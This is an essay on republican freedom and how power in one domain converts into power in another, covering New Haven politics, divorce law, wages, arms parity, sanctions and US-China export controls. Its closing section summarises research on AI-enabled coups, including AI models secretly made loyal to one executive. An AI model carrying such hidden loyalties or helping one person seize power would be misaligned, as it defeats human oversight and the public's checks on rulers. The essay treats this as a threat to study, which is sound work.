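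In the late 1950s Dahl studied New Haven, Connecticut, to find out who governs a city where nearly every adult can vote but money, education and social position are very unequal. In 1957 the city's fifty largest property owners, fewer than one taxpayer in 1,600, held nearly a third of the assessed value of its real property.

In *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl reconstructed decisions about party nominations, public education and urban redevelopment. He counted people as having direct influence if they successfully initiated or vetoed a proposal. Few people did so in any area, and they were mostly different people in each. *Democracy's Power Structure*, a review of the book, describes the leaders as specialised, with the mayor as the common link between them. For example, businessmen were active in redevelopment but not in running the schools.

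Dahl concluded that New Haven had "dispersed inequalities" by the 1950s, meaning that people were still very unequal, but someone far ahead in one resource was no longer likely to be ahead in all the others. Until about 1840, a small group of old families had most of the wealth and education and the leading positions in government and the church. Industrialists then took over the wealth and the public offices. Later, politicians from immigrant families won the offices from the industrialists through their popularity with voters.

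In this history, people often turned one kind of power into another. The new politicians used their popularity to win office, and office gave them city jobs to hand out, which brought them influence over further decisions. Dahl found that several groups had some form of power to convert, but none could convert it into control of everything.

Dahl points out that if the same people led in every area and agreed with one another, they could pool their resources, and citizens would depend on them for information about the alternatives. But if leaders compete, a shopkeeper the mayor has mistreated can complain to one of the mayor's rivals.

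### Domhoff's elite

The sociologist G. William Domhoff restudied New Haven and reached a very different conclusion from Dahl's. He describes his findings in *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?*, an online account of the research behind his 1978 book, *Who Really Rules?*

Dahl compared 231 families who attended the local debutante ball with 238 leading figures in business, and found only 24 people in both groups. Domhoff thought both lists were poor, because the ball left out most of the upper class and the business list included car dealers and motel owners. He instead used membership of three exclusive clubs to identify the upper class, and traced which large firms shared directors to identify the business community. Of the 319 local directors and law partners in this network, 56 per cent belonged to at least one of the clubs. At the largest bank, 24 of the 25 directors did. Even on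 Dahl's own business list, 43 per cent were club members.

This is good evidence that wealth and social standing went together in New Haven, but it does not show that either turned into political power, because rich people can dine together regularly without governing the city. To show that link, Domhoff relies mainly on urban renewal, a federal programme that paid cities to buy and clear land they considered slums and resell it to developers, businesses and universities.

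Dahl gave the mayor, Richard Lee, most of the credit for New Haven's urban renewal programme and said Lee had to coax a reluctant business community into supporting it. Domhoff argues that the business community and Yale had wanted the programme before Lee took office, and that it took off in the mid-1950s because the federal law changed, the state's highest court ruled on whether urban renewal was constitutional, and the state agreed to pay for a highway. He attributes the size of the city's grants mostly to Yale, one of whose trustees, Senator Prescott Bush, sat on the Senate's urban renewal committee. By 1972 New Haven had received $1,018 per resident, more than twice as much as Newark, the next highest.

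The two accounts conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Domhoff accepts that Lee and his staff were very important in carrying out the programme, and that they almost completely controlled it by the time Dahl began his research in 1957. So Dahl may be right about who was making the decisions then, and Domhoff may be right that business leaders and Yale had done much to put redevelopment on the agenda.

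Domhoff's argument about the schools is weaker. Dahl looked at eight decisions about education and found no business leaders behind any of them. Domhoff replies that most business leaders lived in the suburbs or used private schools, so they cared only about the cost. He says they could control the cost because businesspeople filled the city's Board of Finance, whose budgets the elected aldermen could cut but not increase. But the mayor appointed the board, so it is hard to tell from its membership whether the businesspeople controlled the mayor or he was using them. Domhoff is also not a neutral judge, since he holds in *The Class-Domination Theory of Power* that the owners of income-producing land and businesses have had predominant power in the United States since 1776.

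A republican would also worry that Dahl's method of counting proposals and vetoes leaves out power that nobody needs to use. An official at the redevelopment agency told one of Dahl's assistants that nothing in New Haven got done without the support of the First New Haven National Bank. If he was right, the bank would seldom have had to veto anything, because nobody would have bothered to propose a plan it disliked. One official's opinion does not prove that the bank had this power, but a list of decisions could not rule it out.

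Influence over decisions also differs from domination. Suppose a city wants to clear the street where a family lives. The family will lose their home whether the mayor or the bank proposed the clearance, so they care about whether anything could stop it. If they can challenge it in a fair hearing, its backers may have enormous influence without having the family at their mercy. Neither Dahl nor Domhoff set out to measure whether people had this kind of protection.

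### A small model of conversion

Even if advantages do convert, it doesn't follow that removing an advantage in one domain will end domination in another. A simple model shows why. Take Torvald and Nora again, and suppose that his power over her at home is

*P* = *L* + *cG*.

*L* is the local part, the power he would have at home even if they were equals everywhere else, for instance because of family law or custom. *G* is his lead in another domain, here earnings. The conversion rate, *c*, is how much power at home each unit of that lead gives him. Suppose he earns 50 units more than she does, and he dominates her if *P* is above 20. The numbers are invented for illustration, and Dahl's doubts about putting different kinds of power on one scale apply to all of them.

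| Source of his power at home | *L* | *c* | *P* now | *P* if they earn the same | Does he still dominate her? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Family law only | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 | Yes, as much as before |
| Custom and money | 40 | 0.4 | 60 | 40 | Yes, but less |
| Mostly money | 10 | 1 | 60 | 10 | No |

Torvald has the same power in all three cases today, so Nora can't tell from its size whether equal pay would free her. She would have to know where it comes from. When it comes mostly from money, she doesn't need equal pay, because cutting his lead to 10 would bring *P* down to 20. When it comes from custom and money together, equal pay is not enough. She would have to earn 50 units more than he does, and her money would have to count for as much at home as his did.

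In this model, the persistence claim is true whenever *L* alone is above the threshold. The containment claim is true only if *c* is close to zero. Both are false when Torvald's power comes mostly from money, because his lead in earnings then gives him power in the home, and removing that lead ends his domination there.

The model doesn't account for changes in *L*. *L* falls if women use political power to rewrite family law, as they eventually did on marital rape.

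### Easier divorce

Many American states, beginning with California in 1969, introduced unilateral divorce, which lets one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent. Before that, a wife whose husband refused a divorce had to prove in court that he was at fault. She could leave him without a divorce, but she could not remarry or take a share of their property.

Economic theories differ on whether such a change should affect couples who stay together. If husband and wife want the same things, they have nothing to bargain over. If they bargain by threatening to stop cooperating while staying married, divorce law makes little difference. But if they bargain by threatening to leave, a wife who can get a divorce on her own has a much stronger threat than one who can't. The reform is mainly a change in the law of marriage, so in the model it lowers *L*. It also makes her prospects outside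 the marriage matter more within it.

*Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (Stevenson and Wolfers, 2006) compares states that introduced unilateral divorce with states that either already had it or had not adopted it. It uses national surveys from 1976 and 1985 that asked couples how they settled conflicts. The share of households reporting violence by the husband fell by 1.7 percentage points in the reforming states and rose by 2.5 points in the others. The 4.2-point difference is about a third of the average share, 11.7 per cent.

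Stevenson and Wolfers acknowledge that the surveys were poorly timed, because 31 of the 37 reforming jurisdictions had already changed their laws by 1976. The surveys also covered only couples living together, so violence could have fallen simply because violent couples had split up. Stevenson and Wolfers think this is only part of the explanation, because the share of people who were married fell by just 1 or 2 per cent in the decade after reform. Even if all the lost marriages had been violent, that would account for at most about half of the fall in violence.

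Their suicide data cover a much longer period, from 1964 to 1996. Women's suicide rate fell by an average of 8 to 10 per cent over the twenty years after reform, mostly among women between 25 and 65. Men's suicide rate showed no clear change. When Stevenson and Wolfers allowed each state to have its own trend, the estimates for women were only slightly smaller, but they became too imprecise to rule out that the reform had no effect. The number of women killed by their partners also fell by about 10 per cent, though that decline may have begun before the laws changed.

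If these results are right, a change in what wives could do about a bad marriage made many of them safer. But a fall in violence is an imperfect guide to a fall in domination. In about 88 per cent of the households surveyed, the husband had reportedly not been violent in the past year. Under the old law, many of those husbands could still have kept their wives from getting a divorce. The reform took that power away from them too, but this doesn't show up in the figures for violence because there was no violence to reduce. Violence can also fall while domination stays the same, for instance if a wife learns to avoid being hit by giving in to her husband on everything.

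### Women's wages

Earnings are a better test than divorce law of whether power in one domain turns into power in another, because they come from outside the home. *Domestic violence victimization among Chinese women* cites mixed evidence on earnings. Some of the research it cites suggests that a smaller gap between men's and women's wages reduces violence against women, but in other research women were more likely to suffer violence if they earned more than their husbands, or had a job when their husbands did not.

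Some of the evidence that a smaller pay gap reduces violence against women comes from California hospital records, which show how many women were admitted after an assault each year between 1990 and 2003. Because abuse can itself lower a woman's earnings, the estimates use the wages that women and men in each county could expect, given which industries employed them locally and how wages in those industries grew in the rest of the state. Admissions fell by 36 per cent after allowing for a general decline in hospital use, and the narrowing of the expected wage gap explains about 9 per cent of that fall, or about three percentage points.

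The effect is modest, and the records include assaults by strangers. But its pattern fits the theory that wives bargain by threatening to leave. The whole effect appeared at weekends, which counts against the idea that women with jobs are safer only because they see less of their husbands. The theory also implies that higher wages should protect even a wife who has no job, because her bargaining power depends on what she could earn if she left. This should appeal to republicans, since it means that an option can protect her even if she never takes it.

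A policy that raises wages may not give women this protection, however. Spain raised its minimum wage in 2019, and *Economic policy and psychological violence* links the reform to a 40 per cent increase in reported partner violence, mostly psychological abuse. In the couples it covers, women's employment fell slightly and their partners' employment rose, so the reform may have weakened many women's position at home even though it raised their legal minimum pay. This does not explain every case, because abuse also increased among women whose partners were five years older, and these women's employment had not fallen. Some of those men may have felt their role in the family was threatened, or used abuse to get something they wanted.

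### Wives who earn more

Suppose Nora takes a job and earns twice what Torvald does. If money gives a husband power at home, we might expect it to give a wife just as much.

Tichenor (2005), in *Maintaining Men's Dominance*, interviewed husbands and wives in 30 couples in which the wife earned substantially more, and found that the husbands kept their power in the marriage despite earning less. According to the publisher's summary of her book *Earning More and Getting Less*, men have historically gained considerable power over financial and household decisions by bringing home most of the income, but women who do so have not. The wives helped preserve their husbands' dominance instead of using their incomes to negotiate more equal marriages. Tichenor connects this to the couples' expectation that a man should be the breadwinner and a woman the homemaker.

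Thirty interviews can't show how common this is, and couples may have changed since 2005. But the interviews suggest that the conversion rate depends on who has the money as well as how much they have. In the model, Torvald may get 0.4 units of power at home from each unit of his lead, while Nora gets 0.1 from each unit of hers. She would then need a lead of 200 rather than 50 to bring his power down from 40 to 20.

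Whether these husbands dominate their wives is a separate question. Nora may let Torvald make the decisions because she prefers it, knowing that she could stop at any time and could afford to leave. He would then be much like the friend with the key to the drinks cabinet, with power only on terms that Nora can revoke. But if she defers because he would otherwise make her life miserable, and she would lose the children or her family's support if she left, her salary has done little to free her. These two marriages could look the same to an interviewer who asks only who makes the decisions.

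### From votes to wages

People with very little power can also convert gains in one domain into power in another, though most worries about conversion concern people who already have too much. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 enabled large numbers of Black Americans to vote in places that had kept them from the polls. The federal government enforced it more strongly in some counties than in others, which let researchers study how political power affects pay.

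The economists Aneja and Avenancio-León, in *The Effect of Political Power on Labor Market Inequality*, found that the wage gap between Black and white workers narrowed more between 1950 and 1980 in counties where the government protected voting rights more strongly. *Voting rights equal economic progress*, Equitable Growth's summary of this research for a wider audience, compares neighbouring jurisdictions and puts the gain in Black workers' wages, relative to those of comparable white workers, at 5.5 percentage points. This comparison helps to rule out a region-wide move towards fairness as the explanation, though neighbouring counties can still differ in ways that affect wages.

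Black workers' position seems to have improved because of what governments did once Black people could vote. Aneja and Avenancio-León find evidence of more public jobs for Black workers, more redistribution, and better enforcement of affirmative action and laws against discrimination.

Antidiscrimination laws, public jobs and redistribution could all raise wages, but they affect domination differently. A law against discrimination, if enforced, directly limits what an employer can do. A public job gives a worker somewhere else to go, which makes a private employer's threat to dismiss him less frightening. Redistribution gives him more money, and savings may make it easier to quit, but it otherwise leaves the employer's power over him unchanged. A 5.5-point gain in wages could come from any mixture of these, so the figure alone does not show how much less Black workers had to fear from their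 employers.

The effect also seems to work in reverse. Equitable Growth cites historical research finding that, under enforced segregation, restrictions on Black voting led to lower wages for Black workers and fewer teachers per child in Black schools, partly because politicians had no incentive to spend money on people who could not vote. In 2013 the Supreme Court's decision in Shelby County v. Holder removed much of the Voting Rights Act's force, and a follow-up study by Aneja and Avenancio-León found that the wage gap then got worse. A Black worker could therefore lose some of what he had gained from the Act even if his employer did nothing to weaken his right to vote.

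## Can states be equals in arms and still dominate one another?

The Voting Rights Act could raise Black workers' wages because the federal government enforced it against counties that resisted. Sovereign states have no government above them to do the same. A weak state that fears a strong one must rely mostly on allies, money or weapons of its own, and parity in arms may be the most it can hope for. Whether parity would free it from domination depends on what else the strong state can do to it.

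### What a dominated state loses

Republican freedom belongs to individual people, so republicans need a reason to care what happens to states. Pettit (2016), in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, says outright that he sees nothing bad in the domination of a corporate body as such. He cares about it because of the citizens. (Kolodny, who thinks only natural persons can be anyone's inferior, would also trace the complaint back to them.)

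Suppose the citizens of a small country control their government through elections and courts, and they vote for a higher tax on mining companies. A larger neighbour threatens to close the border, and the government drops the tax. The neighbour now has some control over the country's taxes through the country's own officials, and the citizens have less control than they thought.

A free people therefore needs both control over its state and a state that outsiders cannot dominate. Pettit calls the choices that need protection "sovereign liberties", by analogy with the basic liberties of individuals. All peoples must be able to exercise them at the same time. They do not include interfering with other peoples by military, economic or diplomatic means, except perhaps in retaliation. Nor do they include taking more than a fair share of the world's fish or oppressing one's own citizens. Pettit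 leaves the full list to a long international debate, but it would presumably include the mining tax.

Pettit also mentions threats from bodies other than states, including multinational corporations, terrorist networks, transnational churches, and organisations that states have set up, such as the International Monetary Fund. A company that threatens to move its factories abroad unless the government cuts corporation tax does much what the neighbour did. In *What is a Free State?*, Laborde and Ronzoni argue that globalisation has created new opportunities for both kinds of domination, and that citizens of a dominated state are themselves exposed to domination.

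Pettit proposes a "straight-talk test" to judge whether a people has enough protection. The representatives of different countries should be able to deal frankly with one another, without any of them having to plead or being entitled to give orders. He admits that this is less vivid than the eyeball test.

The answer is less clear for states whose citizens have little control over their government. Pettit holds that only a state that represents its people has a claim of its own against domination, since protecting an oppressive state could license mass murder. Gädeke (2016), in *The Domination of States*, objects that even an oppressed people keeps a fundamental power to constitute itself politically, and that an outsider who dominates its state dominates the people in that respect. She also denies that the good an outsider might do on particular occasions can justify a standing power over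 a state. Her view seems better for the cases below. Soviet citizens did not have the control over government that Pettit wants, and Chinese citizens do not have it today, but ordinary people in both countries could still lose a great deal to a foreign government that they had no way to challenge.

### Does power carry over from one issue to another?

Wood (2015) argues in *Republican International Relations* that equality in arms would not end domination between states. Even if no state could invade any other, rich states could bully poor ones by threatening an embargo or withholding investment. This is the persistence claim applied to states. It assumes that economic power does not rest on military power, an assumption that specialists in international relations have debated for half a century.

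Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye's *Power and Interdependence* (1977) sets out two models of how power settles disputes between states. In the "overall structure" model, the strongest state, judged above all by military power, gets its way on every issue because it can link a dispute it is losing to one it can win. Parity in arms would then do much to equalise everything else. In the "issue structure" model, each issue has its own distribution of power, and a state that is strong in fishing or finance tends to win disputes in that area. Parity in arms would then leave the other inequalities in place.

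Baldwin is closer to the second view. He argues that scholars exaggerate how easily a resource that works for one purpose can serve another (the fungibility of power), and that they wrongly treat military force as the ultimate basis of power. North Korea's seizure of the *Pueblo*, an American spy ship, in January 1968 illustrates his point well. North Korea had no nuclear weapons and the United States had thousands, but the few American strike aircraft in South Korea were armed for nuclear war, and their crews could not rearm them in time to help. North Korea held the ship's surviving crew for eleven months.

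Robert Art defends the opposite view in *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force* (1996). He argues that force matters well beyond war, because military protection shapes the conditions in which states trade and because governments can link it to other issues. West Germany's dealings with the United States in 1967 fit his argument well. West Germany depended on American troops for its defence and held large dollar reserves that it could have exchanged for American gold. While the two governments were arguing about who should pay for the troops, the president of the German central bank promised in writing not to ask for the gold.

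The two cases are compatible. American military strength gave the United States financial leverage over West Germany because the Germans needed protection that only American soldiers could provide, and both sides knew the soldiers might leave. North Korea needed no such protection. Whether military strength brings power in other areas therefore depends on the relationship, much as earning more than his wife may give one husband power at home and another very little. Because the threat to West Germany was to withdraw protection rather than to attack, a West German army as strong as the American one would have ended this leverage, but not any power that came from another source.

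### How a hub becomes a weapon

The United States has at least one such power. In May 2018 it withdrew from the agreement on Iran's nuclear programme and reimposed sanctions, many of which applied to foreign companies with no presence in the United States. France's finance minister protested that America was not "the economic policeman of the planet". France had its own nuclear weapons, but these did not protect the French oil company Total, which gave up a large gas project in Iran because it could not risk losing access to American banks.

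In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) explain where this power comes from, starting with firms. A bank wants to exchange payment instructions with as many other banks as possible, so it joins the messaging network that most banks already use, which makes that network more attractive to the next bank. The dominant network is SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium. Suppose SWIFT connects 11,000 institutions and a new rival connects 100. A bank that moves to the rival can reach only about 100 others, so it will stay with SWIFT even if the rival is cheaper and more private, unless it expects thousands of banks to move at the same time.

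No government planned this, but a government with authority over such a hub can use it in two ways. It can demand the information that passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards can watch everyone. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Before the First World War, London's position in shipping, finance and insurance similarly let British planners see where strategic goods were going and how to stop them.

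A government with a hub on its territory also needs laws that let it give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman point out that the United States can get information from the big internet companies without asking its allies, but has no domestic institutions for making those companies cut other countries off. They think it can do both in financial messaging, so long as its allies agree. The Iranian case suggests that the allies may not have to agree willingly. SWIFT is under European law and the European Union opposed the new sanctions, but SWIFT still suspended some Iranian banks in November 2018.

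*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor *can* exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. Like Pettit's definition of domination, this one refers to what an actor could do, so the condition exists even when nobody is under sanctions. A bank in Brazil or Kenya that has never dealt with Iran still has to consider what the US Treasury might decide next.

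Keohane and Nye were more optimistic. They expected networks to develop several hubs and become less lopsided as newcomers filled the gaps, and thought mutual dependence would make coercion less attractive. Farrell and Newman reply that important networks have become more centralised over time, at least in the short to medium term. Europe's attempt to get round the sanctions supports their view. Britain, France and Germany set up a company called INSTEX in 2019 to handle trade with Iran without using dollars. It completed one transaction, a shipment of medical goods, and closed in 2023.

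Some goods are much harder to use this way. Farrell and Newman exclude commodities that have many suppliers and need no shared network. In January 1980, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, President Carter cancelled the sale of 17 million tonnes of American grain to the Soviets. The Soviet government bought most of what it needed from Argentina and other exporters.

### What the superpowers equalised in 1972

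By then the Soviet Union had been roughly equal to the United States in nuclear weapons for about a decade. On 26 May 1972, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow, known together as SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The first, a treaty, limited each side to two missile-defence sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each. The second froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years.

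There can be a reason to limit even a purely defensive weapon, because a state that is safe at home could send its mobile forces abroad with less to fear. Wood raises this objection to the old idea, from the Scottish writer Andrew Fletcher, that states could be safe without being dangerous if they put their money into fixed forts. The same reasoning applies to missile defences. The treaty limiting them kept both countries vulnerable, and so left their mutual domination in place.

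The freeze on launchers did not make the two sides the same. The figures for bombers and warheads in the table are rough.

| In 1972 | United States | Soviet Union | Limited by SALT I? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launchers for land-based long-range missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 | Yes |
| Most submarine missile launchers allowed | 710 | 950 | Yes |
| Long-range bombers | 450 | 150 | No |
| Warheads and bombs on long-range forces | 5,700 | 2,500 | No |

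Each side could reach its submarine limit only by scrapping older missiles. The Soviet Union was ahead in launchers, and the United States was ahead in the number of warheads it could deliver, partly because it had learned to put several on one missile. Senator Henry Jackson thought the agreement unfair to the United States, and got Congress to ask that any later treaty not leave the country with lower numbers than the Soviet Union. But both sides could still retaliate, so they were equals for the purpose of deterrence by either measure.

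The United States had an advantage over the Soviet Union in trade. In the summer of 1972, after a bad harvest, the Soviet government bought about a quarter of the American wheat crop, partly on American credit. It also wanted its exports to face the same tariffs as other countries' exports. In 1974 Congress refused to allow this unless the Soviet Union let more of its citizens emigrate, a condition meant mainly to help Soviet Jews. Soviet missiles were no use in this dispute, since nobody would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over tariffs. But the American advantage in trade gave the United States little power over Soviet emigration policy. The Soviet government rejected the terms in January 1975, and emigration that year was well below its 1973 level.

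The Soviet Union had an advantage of its own in Europe, where it and its allies had many more tanks than the Western alliance. Nuclear parity may even have made that advantage more useful. In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder described what later became known as the stability-instability paradox, in which two states that are safer from all-out war are freer to fight small ones. Suppose two states can destroy each other whatever happens. Neither can credibly threaten to use nuclear weapons over a border post, because carrying out the threat would be suicidal. If both know this, a state with the stronger army there can take the post without much fear of a nuclear reply.

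American and Soviet behaviour in May 1972 fits this argument. About two weeks before the summit, Nixon ordered the mining of Haiphong, the North Vietnamese port where Soviet ships unloaded supplies, but Brezhnev went ahead with the summit. The usual later example is India and Pakistan, which both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Within a year, Pakistani soldiers had crossed the line that divides Kashmir and seized positions near the town of Kargil. India fought to drive them out but kept its air force on its own side of the line, presumably to stop a small war from growing into a large one.

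That fear is the main reason to doubt the paradox. If small wars can escalate, nuclear weapons deter them too, to some extent. The statistics are also less clear than the theory. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller found in 2015 that pairs of nuclear states were neither significantly less likely than other pairs to go to war with each other nor significantly more inclined to low-level conflict. There have been few such pairs, so this does not rule out a real effect. The persistence claim, however, holds as long as nuclear parity did not remove an advantage in tanks, even if it did not make that advantage worse.

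Smaller countries gained very little from the superpowers' equality. Soviet troops had invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968 to end its government's reforms, and they stayed until 1991. The Central Intelligence Agency spent about $8 million between 1970 and 1973 working against the elected government of Chile. Neither superpower would risk a nuclear war to protect a country in the other's sphere of influence, so each could do more or less what it liked within its own.

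### Chips and magnets

In their dispute over technology, the United States and China each have a strong advantage in a different good. American companies design the most powerful chips for training and running AI models, and the Taiwanese factories that make them rely on American software and machinery. China refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets in cars, missiles and wind turbines.

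The US Commerce Department has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. It claims authority even over chips made abroad if the maker used American technology. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip that the American company Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules.

That same month, two days after President Trump announced very high tariffs, China's Ministry of Commerce began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. In May, Ford closed a car factory in Chicago for a week because it had run out of magnets. Applicants for licences had to explain who would use the magnets and what for, so the scheme gave Chinese officials information as well as a way to stop shipments. These are Farrell and Newman's two effects, although a refining industry is not quite a network in their sense.

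China had apparently tried something like this in 2010, when shipments of rare earths to Japan stopped during a dispute over a fishing boat, but the Chinese government denied ordering it. An export control law passed in 2020 later allowed it to act openly and decide each case separately. In October 2025 it went further and announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export some goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1 per cent of the goods' value. It clearly modelled this requirement on the American rules on foreign-made chips.

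The advantage in minerals seems to have carried over to other issues. In July 2025 the US government said it would license the H20 after all, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked this to a deal on magnets. When Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in South Korea on 30 October, China suspended its October rules for a year. The United States cut some tariffs and suspended, also for a year, a new rule that had extended its restrictions to thousands of companies owned by blacklisted firms. Most older controls on both sides remained. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences for the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip, but not for the newest chips.

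Lutnick had reasons to present the concession on chips as part of a good bargain, and Nvidia had lobbied hard for it. But the timing is hard to explain if an advantage in minerals matters only in disputes about minerals. Baldwin's warning still applies, since China's hold over magnets has not won it the newest chips.

### Do opposite advantages check each other?

Each government clearly restrained the other in October 2025. A simple calculation shows what such restraint depends on. Suppose one state could use a chokepoint to extract a concession worth *g* to it. The other state will retaliate with probability *p*, at a cost of *r* to the first. If the first state cares only about its expected gain, it will hold back when

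*p* × *r* > *g*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States would gain 30 from the concession and lose 100 if China cut off rare earths, and that there is an even chance China would do so if pressed. The expected loss is 50, which is more than the gain, so the United States does not press its demand. If American companies then open enough mines and magnet factories to reduce the loss from a cut-off to 40, the expected loss falls to 20, and the United States presses its demand.

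Both governments are trying to reduce their exposure in this way. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs the country's main rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. China has spent heavily on its own chip industry. Whichever country succeeds first will be able to coerce the other with less to fear, even though both efforts, like a missile shield, look purely defensive.

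The two weapons also work at different speeds. A factory that runs out of magnets stops within weeks, while chips a Chinese company has already installed keep working for years. A short confrontation therefore favours China. A long one favours whichever country finds substitutes sooner, and nobody can be sure which that will be. So the two countries may have opposite advantages without ever being equal on any particular day.

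Even a good balance would leave both sides exposed, as nuclear deterrence does, because each side is restrained only by its own estimate of the consequences. The Ford workers in Chicago, like the citizens of a nuclear state, cannot retaliate for themselves, and they do not take part in the talks.

Third countries are in a worse position, because many have little to retaliate with. If the Dutch could inflict a loss of only 10 on the United States in the example, even certain retaliation would not protect them. The Netherlands faced something like this in 2025. American officials told the Dutch government that Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to escape the American blacklist. On 30 September the Dutch government took powers over the company, citing concerns about how he was running it. China then blocked exports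 from Nexperia's Chinese factories, and carmakers in several countries began to run short of simple chips. The Dutch suspended their order in November, after the United States and China reached their truce.

The Netherlands has some leverage because a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But it has used this leverage largely as the United States wanted, by refusing to let ASML sell those machines to China. Having ASML on its territory has made the Netherlands more useful to the United States and a more likely target for China.

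The truce did not protect Japan either. After the Japanese prime minister said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify a military response by Japan, China banned exports of goods with military uses to Japan's armed forces and to anyone else who might strengthen them. The ban was imposed in January 2026. Japanese officials now have a reason to choose their words carefully that has nothing to do with what Japanese voters want. The straight-talk test is supposed to detect this kind of reason.

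Pettit advises weaker states to combine. A group of countries that all buy magnets, or all supply parts for chip factories, could make retaliation costly enough to matter. But each member would be tempted to make a separate deal, and a group strong enough to resist China could also bully a country outside it.

### One vote each, and five vetoes

On paper, every state already has equal standing, regardless of its power over the others. The UN Charter declares its members' "sovereign equality", and in the General Assembly Tuvalu's vote counts for as much as India's. Pettit mentions in passing that the Security Council departs from this equality in deference to history and power. Only the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France have permanent seats, and each can veto any decision that is not procedural.

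The veto removes a check on France's power, though it does not let France tell Portugal what to do. The Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force against any of the other 188 UN members if enough of its own members agree, but never against one of the five permanent members unless that state consents. The other members cannot change this rule by themselves, because amending the Charter requires the approval of all five. The inequality matters most in a dispute between a permanent member and a country that cannot defend itself.

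Nicaragua took such a dispute to the International Court of Justice in the 1980s, where it had the same standing as the United States. The United States had been arming rebels against the Nicaraguan government and had laid mines near its ports. In June 1986 the court ruled these acts illegal and found that the United States owed compensation. Under the Charter, a state that wins a case can ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment. Nicaragua asked, and in October the United States vetoed the resolution. Five years later a new Nicaraguan government, which depended on American aid, dropped the claim.

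## Is AI one domain of power or a source of power in many?

AI is mostly a source of power in many domains. The same advanced chips can help to design a weapon, decide who gets a bank loan or search a citizen's messages. The United States restricts China's supply of these chips because of what they make possible in other domains.

AI is a domain of power only in the narrower sense that one company or government may have power over another's choices about whether to train a new model, how to test it and whom to sell it to. But people who talk about "parity in AI" between two countries usually mean that the countries have equal amounts of some resource, often without saying which.

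### Four kinds of AI parity

A company trains a large model on thousands of linked chips and can then run many copies of it. A frontier model is among the most capable of its time. Parity could mean at least four things.

| Parity in | What the two parties have in common | How one could still be far ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to a model | Both can use the same model | It can cut the other off |
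| Computing capacity | Both have similar numbers of similar chips | Only one knows how to train a frontier model |
| Ability to build frontier systems | Both can train a model close to the best | It can run far more copies |
| Control over deployed systems | Each can change or switch off the systems that affect it | It gets more useful work out of its own systems |

Suppose the owner of the firm and his employee both pay for the same chatbot. He also installs a system that reads staff messages, ranks people and drafts dismissal letters. She can't see her ranking or switch the system off. Neither of them owns a data centre or could train a model, so they have equal power over AI except in control over deployed systems, which is what matters to her.

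Equal access may still help her. It helps a lot if the chatbot gives her something only he had before, such as legal advice, but much less if it multiplies the power each of them already has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he starts with 10 units of power and she starts with 2. If AI triples both, he has 30 and she has 6, so the gap grows from 8 to 24. If it instead adds 10 to each, he has 20 and she has 12, so he is less than twice as powerful as she is, down from five times.

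Two states can also be closer to parity in one aspect of AI than in another. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025, and China had 15 per cent. (GPUs are the chips that train and run AI models.) If both states ran the same model on all of that capacity, the United States could do about five times as much work as China. In 2024 the United States had forty notable models, China fifteen and Europe three. China was therefore closer to the United States in models than in computing capacity, although the number of models is a poor guide to the quality of the best ones.

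Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the effects of very capable AI, told Gultasli in *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power* that a country with a tenth of the computing power has much less than a tenth of the capability. If he is right, the figures for computing capacity understate the American lead. Middle powers such as India and Japan take the more hopeful view that using AI throughout their economies may matter as much as inventing it. In that case, access would be worth more than Davidson supposes.

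Republicans will recognise that access to AI is weak when someone else can withdraw it. Davidson expects Britain and most of Europe to have the best AI only if the United States chooses to provide it. Segal adds that AI companies could cut off a weaker state during a dispute over taxes or content moderation. A government in this position may use the same model as the Americans every day, but it needs their continuing permission, like the employee whose indulgent employer lets her say what she likes.

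A company that builds the best models may also be vulnerable. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fell out with the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, apparently to punish it, while American forces were still using Claude in operations in Iran. The Pentagon depended on Anthropic's model but could still act against the company, using a power that had nothing to do with building models. Segal reports that in China the Communist Party is clearly in command of the technology companies.

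### An army and an economy that answer to one person

Power is still fairly widely spread. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1 per cent. Within countries, rulers depend on many people who can refuse to cooperate. A president who wants to close parliament needs soldiers to surround it, officials to run the government and workers to keep the electricity on. If the soldiers obey but the workers strike, he may still fail.

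Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that very capable AI could remove all of these obstacles at once. If machines did the work of soldiers, officials and workers, and obeyed only the president, nobody's refusal could stop him. After the coup he could replace the allies who had helped him. He would not need to control every weapon in the country, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

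AI company executives, as well as heads of state, could pose this danger. Davidson and colleagues imagine the head of an AI company telling his AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models build later ones with the same loyalty, and the army eventually uses some of them. Or a few executives might keep the best systems for themselves and use them to plan strategy, invent weapons and break into military computers.

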